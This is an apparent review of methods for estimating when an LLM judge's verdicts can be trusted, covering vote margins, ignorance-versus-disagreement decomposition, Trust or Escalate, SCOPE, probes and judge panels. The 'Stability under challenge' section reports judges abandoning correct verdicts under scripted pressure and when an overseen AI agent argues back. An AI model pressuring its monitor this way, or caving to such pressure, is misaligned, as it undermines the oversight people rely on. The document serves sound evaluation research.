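A predicted split of 60 to 40 can still be a guess. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes a Bayesian model that estimates how much of a judge's uncertainty is ignorance. The judge predicts the share of people who would give each label, written *q̂*. The model counts this prediction as if it were *λ* human labels, then adds the *n* real labels collected so far, with counts *c*. Its estimate of the true shares *p* is

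$$m = \frac{\lambda \hat q + c}{\lambda + n}$$

A regression on the labels already collected determines *λ*, which Lail calls trust. The entropy *H* of the estimate then splits into two parts:

$$H(m) = \underbrace{E[H(p)]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{I(y;p)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

The ignorance term is the amount of information that one more label *y* would be expected to give about the true shares. Suppose the judge predicts 60 to 40 and its prediction is worth five labels. The table shows what happens, in bits, as human labels with the same split come in:

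| Human labels so far | Total uncertainty | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

Total uncertainty and vote margin both depend only on the estimated split. Neither changes unless that split changes, so neither can show whether another label would be useful.

Lail first tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 500 simulated three-sided dice whose true biases were known exactly. The model read a description of each die and predicted how often each side would come up. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to very informative. Each die's bias represented human disagreement, and up to ten revealed rolls represented labels. The model's ignorance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with its actual error and 0.08 with the die's true randomness. Its disagreement estimate had correlations of −0.12 with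 error and 0.45 with randomness, so the model separated ignorance from disagreement.

The judge's stated confidence was badly misleading. It averaged 90.9 out of 100 for dice with uninformative descriptions and 14.8 for dice with the most informative ones, where the predictions were almost perfect. Total uncertainty predicted error on the dice nearly as well as the ignorance estimate did, with a correlation of 0.57, because this judge predicted equal chances when it had no information. A signal like the vote margin can predict error well for a judge that behaves this way.

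The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had labeled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail revealed between zero and ten of these labels per pair, then compared rules for choosing the 10% of pairs that should get another label. The table shows how much of the error each rule removed, where error is the total absolute difference between the estimated and true shares of each label.

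| Pairs chosen for another label | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing by total uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as Lail's method. The fitted trust was nearly the same for every pair, at about five labels, so the method also mostly followed the label counts. This test therefore gives little evidence that one can tell which items a judge is ignorant about. The 15.0 result was also exploratory, and Lail's planned comparison was inconclusive.

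In this study, Lail asked the judge to predict percentages rather than vote repeatedly, so the 8.2 isn't a direct result for the vote margin.

### An error alarm or a measure of ambiguity?

The case for treating a narrow margin as a sign of error is strongest when the answer can be checked. People's tastes can't explain a split over the value of f(2), and another run, a calculator or an expert can settle the question.

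The argument that a split vote measures ambiguity rests on evidence that models are uncertain about the same items as people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models agreed with human labels much less often on texts that divided the human annotators. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were more likely to answer "hard to say" on legal questions where three annotators disagreed. Neither result comes from repeated votes by one judge, but Yagubyan's finding that judges made unstable choices between near-equal answers is also consistent with the argument.

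If ambiguity causes many of the splits, vote margin should predict errors less well on ambiguous items. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that common measures of a language model's uncertainty worked well when each question had one answer, but were close to random on ambiguous questions. When several answers are valid, even an accurate model should vary between them, so variation no longer indicates missing knowledge. *MAQA* (2024) likewise found that uncertainty measures were worse at detecting errors on questions with several correct answers.

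Knowing which items are ambiguous can recover some of the predictive power lost to ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about ambiguity to uncertainty measures improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested. The best AUROC was 0.904, on trivia questions. A developer could similarly use one escalation rule for factual items and another for matters of taste.

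The evidence seems to support using the margin to flag likely errors on checkable items more than using it to measure ambiguity in preferences. The margin correlates only weakly with human disagreement, and judges often vote almost unanimously where people are divided. Radharapu and colleagues also found vote share about as poorly calibrated on human preferences as on checkable answers. A close vote on a matter of taste is still a good reason to report the two answers as similar, but a lopsided vote is poor evidence that people agree.

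### Data that would tell them apart

The most useful dataset would have many votes from one judge and labels from many people on the same items. Each combination of the two has a different explanation:

| | People mostly agree | People are divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Close vote** | The judge is unsure, and escalation could help | The vote may reflect real disagreement |
| **Lopsided vote** | The judge is reliably right or reliably wrong | The judge is missing the disagreement |

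If a narrow margin mainly signals judging error, close votes should be common where people agree but the item is hard for the judge, and a stronger judge should split less on those items. If the margin mainly measures ambiguity, close votes should be concentrated on items that divide people, and even a stronger judge should split on them. Running a judge ten times on each ChaosNLI pair would be an inexpensive first test, though those are not pairs of answers to compare. Ten human labels per item would be too few, since a 6 to 4 split among ten people is compatible with a true share from 31% to 83%. With 100 people, a 60 to 40 split narrows that range to between 50% and 69%.

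Even a precise human share can be misleading if raters have to pick one answer. Suppose everyone finds both wedding replies acceptable, but 60% pick the warm one when forced to choose. The labels look the same as if 60% accepted only the warm reply and 40% accepted only the brisk one. Guerdan and colleagues express this as

$$O = F E\,\theta$$

where *θ* gives the share of people who would accept each set of answers after careful thought, *E* describes careless mistakes, *F* describes how people pick one answer from those they accept, and *O* is the split that results. Different values of *θ* can produce the same *O*. Letting raters mark every acceptable answer gets around the forced choice. If everyone accepts both replies, neither verdict is an error, however the judge's votes split.

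Developers could also test the judge by making the criteria more specific. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) clarifies an input in several ways and measures how much a model's answers differ across these versions. For the wedding replies, one prompt could ask for the kinder reply and another for the quicker one to read. If the judge votes 10 to 0 for the warm reply under the first prompt and 10 to 0 for the brisk reply under the second, the original split probably came from the vague criteria. If it still splits 6 to 4 under both, ignorance or noise is more likely. *From Answers to Interpretations* warns that such tests can mislead, because a model's answers also depend on what it knows, and recommends measuring ambiguity directly from the possible interpretations.

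## What catches errors that resampling misses?

If a judge votes 10 to 0 for the wrong solution to the f(2) question, an eleventh run will almost certainly agree. To catch this kind of error, a warning sign has to change something that repeated runs keep the same, such as the order of the answers, or measure something other than the verdict. These are the main candidates:

| Signal | Runs per item | What else it requires | Unanimous errors it could flag |
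|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 1 | Access to token probabilities, and a judge that doesn't reason in writing | Those where the judge's preference is strong but not overwhelming |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Nothing | Those where the judge reports doubt but still picks a side |
| Probe on internal activations | 1 | The model's weights and many labelled verdicts | Those that resemble past errors inside the network |
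| Reversed answer order | 2 | Nothing | Those caused by position |
| Reworded prompt or new examples | 2 or more | Several prompts | Those that depend on the wording |
| Votes from other models | 1 per model | Access to the models | Those that other models don't share |
| Challenging the verdict | 2 or more | A scripted objection | Those that the judge gives up easily |

None of these methods will catch a mistake that the judge makes confidently under every prompt and that the other models also make. Catching it requires an outside check, such as computing f(2) with a calculator, which is cheaper than any method in the table.

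### Signals from a single run

When a judge answers without written reasoning, the probability of its verdict token can distinguish a 97% preference from a 99.99% one, even though ten repeated votes would usually all match in either case. Badshah and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.80 for this signal with four such open judges. The signal is much weaker after written reasoning. Radharapu and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.52 or lower for five of the seven reasoning judges they tested on JudgeBench, though JudgeBench is also a harder benchmark, which may explain part of the gap.

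Results for stated confidence are inconsistent. In the tests by Badshah and colleagues, its AUROCs were 0.45 to 0.50, no better than guessing. It usually did better in the earlier tests of reasoning judges and student-work graders.

A probe is a small model that predicts something from a larger model's activations, the numbers the larger model computes while processing text. Radharapu and colleagues took a judge's activations at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the network. They fitted a linear regression to these activations to predict whether the verdict was right, using the Brier score as the training loss. On PPE Correctness, the probe had a lower ECE than the share of ten votes for seven of the eight judges, with about a tenth of the computation.

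The probe improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of errors, which escalation depends on. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of semantic entropy for four judges, lower for two and the same for one. Probes may still catch unanimous errors, because a classifier on internal activations was the best detector of self-consistent errors in the tests by Tan and colleagues. Running a probe on a judge's unanimous verdicts would test this directly.

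### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that starts with a cheap judge and passes doubtful items to stronger ones. The user chooses how often accepted verdicts should agree with people, for example 85% of the time. The method works as follows:

1. Collect about 500 pairs of answers with human preference labels.
2. Write five prompts for each judge. Each prompt contains five example comparisons along with the choices that one human annotator made, so that the judge imitates that annotator.
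3. Run the judge once with each prompt and average the probabilities it gives to the two answers. The larger average is the judge's confidence.
4. Use the labelled pairs to find the lowest confidence at which the judge's verdicts reliably meet the target.
5. Give each new item to the cheapest judge. If its confidence is high enough, accept the verdict. Otherwise, try the next judge, and if no judge is confident enough, leave the item to a person.

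Jung and colleagues call the prompts "simulated annotators". When a dataset has only one label per item, the prompts use different examples instead of different people's choices.

Step 4 has to allow for luck in the labelled sample. Suppose that *n* labelled verdicts clear some cut-off and *e* of them are wrong. The method calculates an upper bound on the true error rate,

$$\hat R^{+}=\sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le e)\ge\delta\}$$

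which is the highest rate *R* at which *e* or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least *δ*. It begins with the strictest cut-off, loosens it step by step, and stops just before the bound first exceeds the allowed error rate. If the allowed rate is 10% and *δ* is 0.1, a cut-off passes with 22 accepted verdicts and no errors, or with 100 and at most 5 errors. The chance of choosing a cut-off that misses the target is then at most *δ*. With several judges, the method divides *δ* equally among them.

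The table compares confidence signals for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a set of summaries.

| Signal | AlpacaEval ECE | AlpacaEval AUROC | TL;DR ECE | TL;DR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts with random choices in the examples | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
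| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Prompts with random choices can't reflect anyone's preferences, but they produced at least three-quarters of the improvement in calibration. So most of that improvement seems to come from averaging over different prompts.

Jung and colleagues also tried resampling Mistral 7B, a small model, 20 times per item with written reasoning. They averaged the verdict probabilities, which is probably close to taking a vote share. For this judge, repeating one prompt was less informative than using five simulated annotators, each with a different prompt. The AUROC was 0.527 versus 0.632 on AlpacaEval and 0.637 versus 0.654 on TL;DR.

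On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of items. With a target of 85% agreement, the full method accepted verdicts on 63.2% of items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 supplied 17.5% of the accepted verdicts, and Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 supplied the rest. Accepting every GPT-4 verdict with at least 85% confidence met the target in 0.1% of splits.

Using all five prompts cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every item, while using one prompt per judge cost 0.66 times as much and still accepted 60.9% of items. The four extra prompts added 2.3 percentage points of coverage but more than quadrupled the cost.

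The guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts as a whole. If 90% of them concern chat questions and have a 5% error rate, and the other 10% concern code and have a 50% error rate, the overall rate is 9.5%. That meets a target of 10% even though the verdicts on code are worthless.

### SCOPE

SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, requires only two runs per item but also needs token probabilities. It has four steps:

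1. Run the judge on the pair in both orders, without written reasoning.
2. Average the two probabilities for answer A to get *p̄*, and pick A if *p̄* is above one half.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged preference, *s* = −*p̄* log *p̄* − (1 − *p̄*) log(1 − *p̄*).
4. Accept the verdict if *s* is below a cut-off chosen on labelled items.

Suppose a judge gives answer B a probability of 0.95 when B comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The average is 0.625, so the verdict is B, but the entropy is 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69. If the judge had seen only the order with B first, the entropy would have been 0.20.

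For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the averaged probability had an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.704 for the single-order probability. The averaged probability had the higher AUROC for all four judges on all three benchmarks, but sometimes by as little as 0.001.

It also beat simulated annotators in all six comparisons. For the same judge on MT-Bench, its AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.600 for simulated annotators. This comparison is somewhat unfair because Badshah and colleagues counted how many simulated annotators agreed, whereas Jung and colleagues average the annotators' probabilities.

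To choose the cut-off, SCOPE uses a conformal method, which means that it sets a threshold on labelled examples with a small correction for the next, unseen one. If *k* labelled verdicts fall below a cut-off and *e* of them are wrong, the rule for an allowed error rate *α* amounts to

$$\frac{e+1}{k}\le\alpha$$

SCOPE picks the loosest cut-off that satisfies this. With 100 accepted verdicts and an allowed error rate of 10%, it permits 9 errors, while the method of Jung and colleagues permits 5. SCOPE permits more because it is designed to control the average error rate over many possible labelled samples. A developer has only one such sample, so the error rate they get may exceed the allowed rate.

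The table shows how many verdicts SCOPE accepted at an allowed error rate of 10%, using 1,000 labelled items from each benchmark.

| Judge | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 43% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 47% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 55% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 58% | 94% |

Accepted verdicts had an average error rate of 9.7% to 9.9% in every case. Without filtering, the same judges were wrong on 22% to 27% of the MT-Bench items.

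These results are good, but the claimed guarantee doesn't hold in general. The proof treats the next item as interchangeable with the labelled items, even though the rule picks the cut-off to suit the labelled ones. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of items and its entropy is unrelated to its errors. No cut-off can reduce the error rate below 12%. But there is a 28% chance that the ten labelled verdicts with the lowest entropy are all right, which is enough for SCOPE to start accepting verdicts at an allowed error rate of 10%. With many labelled items and an informative signal, this problem should be small.

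### Learning a better confidence score

Both methods accept more verdicts when higher confidence reliably means fewer errors. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found cases where agreement with people did not rise with the confidence of simulated annotators. They trained a small neural network to produce a better score from the judge's probabilities under many prompts. The training penalizes the network whenever a right verdict doesn't score higher than a wrong one by a set amount, which is the "margin" in the title and is unrelated to vote margin.

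The learned score's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of simulated annotators for three judges on each of four datasets. But it requires about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset and a separate prompt for every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, that is 5 × 31 = 155 runs per item.

Jin and colleagues also used the score in the cascade from *Trust or Escalate*. The target was 85% agreement, which at least 90% of data splits should meet. On HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, one cascade met the target in 47% of splits with simulated annotators and 52% with the learned score. So many failures seem more likely to come from a mismatch between the labelled and test items, or a fault in the implementation, than from poorly ordered confidence. When a method tests cut-offs from the strictest down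 and stops at the first failure, poor ordering makes it stop early and accept fewer verdicts, but doesn't make a bad cut-off more likely to pass.

### Votes from other models

Ba and colleagues developed a risk score called SCUR for their panels of judges. Each vote comes from a different model, so their results are not evidence about one judge's repeated votes. SCUR needs no reference labels. It fits a statistical model to the judges' token probabilities and derives three warning signs for each item:

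- how close the panel's overall preference is to an even split
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far it departs from what the other judges' answers would predict
- how much the judges' preferences change when the answer order or the grading instructions change

SCUR converts each sign to a percentile *z* between 0 and 1 and combines them as

$$\text{risk} = 1-\left[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\right]^{1/3}$$

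With this formula, one extreme sign is enough to flag an item. For example, the panel voted unanimously for the wrong answer on one Chatbot Arena item. The first two signs were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but the third was almost exactly 1, so the formula gave a risk of 0.97.

The table gives the AUROC for predicting wrong majority verdicts. Vote entropy uses only the votes, and probability entropy uses the average of the judges' token probabilities.

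| Benchmark | Judges | Vote entropy | Probability entropy | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 6 | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| MMLU | 17 | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| *LLMBar* | 5 | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² (chatbot answers) | 5 | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

On average, replacing votes with probabilities accounts for about 60% of SCUR's gain over vote entropy. SCUR's lead over probability entropy is under 0.01 on HaluEval and MMLU, the two benchmarks without changes of order or instructions. The lead is larger on the other three, which suggests that changing the prompt helps. But LLMBar and LLMEval² had only 83 and 40 test items per trial, so their results are imprecise.

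Ba and colleagues also tested whether SCUR could find errors where the panel mostly agreed. Among items with at least 80% agreement, it had the highest average AUROC on all five benchmarks. A stricter test included only items with unanimous votes, so vote entropy could do no better than 0.5. SCUR reached 0.693 and probability entropy 0.610. Other signals can therefore detect differences in risk among items with identical votes. A similar test on one judge's 10 to 0 verdicts would be valuable.

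### Why more judges add less than they seem to

Adding judges to a panel helps less if they make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the earlier formula for correlated votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is now the average correlation between two judges' errors. Their main panel had ten judges, five open models with two prompts each. Its *ρ* was 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The 3.5 figure describes how precise the average vote is, so it doesn't mean that 3 or 4 judges could replace the panel.

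Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of RewardBench pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was 0.07.

It might seem best, then, to check a frontier judge with a small open model, but the small model's own mistakes cause many false alarms. Suppose the first judge is right 92% of the time and a developer escalates every item on which a second judge disagrees. With accuracies and correlations like those that Hossain and colleagues measured, the results would be:

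| Second judge | Items escalated | First judge's errors caught | Error rate among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 6.5% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Small open model, 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 35% | 55% | 5.5% |

The frontier model is the better choice here because it has a slightly lower error rate with less than a fifth of the escalations. A second judge's independence is valuable only if that judge is also accurate.

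### Stability under challenge

A judge that gives the same verdict when asked again may still change it when challenged. *Jagged Judges* tested nine frontier models on borderline items about safety, toxicity, political answers and AI-written text. Repeating the request at temperature 0, adding random characters to the prompt or reversing the order of two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts on average, depending on the judge. After a single scripted challenge, such as a mild doubt or a false claim that three reviewers disagreed, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%.

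Claude 4.6 Opus changed 2% of its verdicts under repetition, the lowest rate of any judge tested, but 44% under sustained pressure. When another model argued against the judges for ten turns, they changed 62% to 91% of their verdicts, depending on the task. A judge with near-perfect repeatability may therefore still change its verdict during an appeal or when the AI agent it oversees argues back.

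Challenging a judge is a poor way to correct its verdicts. Where reference labels existed, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from the label, as did 70% of those caused by the arguing model. A changed verdict could still serve as a warning, depending on the judge's original accuracy. Suppose a judge is right on 750 of 1,000 items and changes 200 verdicts, 120 of them from right to wrong. It has changed 16% of its right verdicts and 32% of its wrong ones, so a change signals a higher risk that the original verdict was wrong. If the judge had been right on only 600 items and made the same number of each kind of change, both rates would be 20%, and the changed verdicts would be no more likely than the others to have been wrong originally.

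*Jagged Judges* also looked for low-compute ways to predict which verdicts would change under challenge. Agreement among the nine models before any challenge had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with stability, compared with 0.42 for one model's repeatability at temperature 0 and 0.37 for stability under reordering. This suggests that votes from other models are more informative than repeated votes from one model. However, the study predicted instability rather than error, and temperature 0 leaves little variation to measure.

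### A procedure for using the margin

A developer who wants to use the vote margin has to find out how well it works for a particular judge and task. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. **Collect labelled items.** Draw them at random from the items that the judge will handle in use, because a set of deliberately hard cases will give the wrong error rates. Fix the model, prompt, temperature and number of votes, and show each answer first in half of the runs.
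2. **Plot the error rate at each margin.** If there are enough labels, do this separately for each type of item.
3. **Check the unanimous verdicts on their own.** If 59 of them contain no errors, their true error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. If there is one error, it takes 93. If unanimous verdicts are wrong too often, no cut-off on the margin can fix this, and the developer needs another signal or a better judge.
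4. **Set the threshold.** Start with unanimous verdicts only, then admit closer votes one step at a time, and stop before the upper bound on the error rate exceeds the limit.
5. **Audit a random sample of accepted verdicts.** Reviewing only escalated items will never uncover unanimous errors, and the error rates can change when the provider updates the model or the items change.

Suppose a judge votes ten times on each of 500 labelled items, and the developer wants 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong. Jung and colleagues use the upper bound below.

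| Votes accepted | Items | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 only | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 9–1 or wider | 370 | 24 | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 8–2 or wider | 420 | 36 | 8.6% | 10.6% |

The developer should accept votes of 9 to 1 or wider, which covers 74% of the items. Including 8 to 2 votes gives an observed error rate below 10%, but the sample is too small to be confident that the true rate is also below 10%. If a later audit of 200 accepted verdicts finds 21 or more errors, the developer should suspect that something has changed, because an error rate of 6.5% would produce that many only about 2% of the time.

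### When the extra runs are not worth it

If the goal is to rank models, judging more items is usually better than judging the same items repeatedly. With the correlation of 0.52 from the earlier three-group example, judging 100 items ten times each gives an average about as precise as judging 176 items once each. The same 1,000 runs could instead judge 1,000 different items once each.

Repeated runs are also a waste if the judge answers with a single token and the provider reports that token's probability. They add little when a judge almost always gives the same verdict on an item, which a developer can check by running the judge two or three times on the labelled items. A single run of a stronger judge may cost less than ten runs of a weak one and make fewer errors, so it is worth comparing the two at equal cost.

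Escalation also has to produce better verdicts. Lail and Markham used the spread of one model's grades to decide when to consult a larger one, and this method worked no better than simpler ways of spending the same money.

The extra runs are easiest to justify when wrong verdicts have serious consequences, the provider hides token probabilities, and the labelled items show many more errors among split votes than among unanimous ones. A developer who accepts only unanimous verdicts can also save runs by stopping at the first disagreement, since that item will go to review regardless of the remaining runs.
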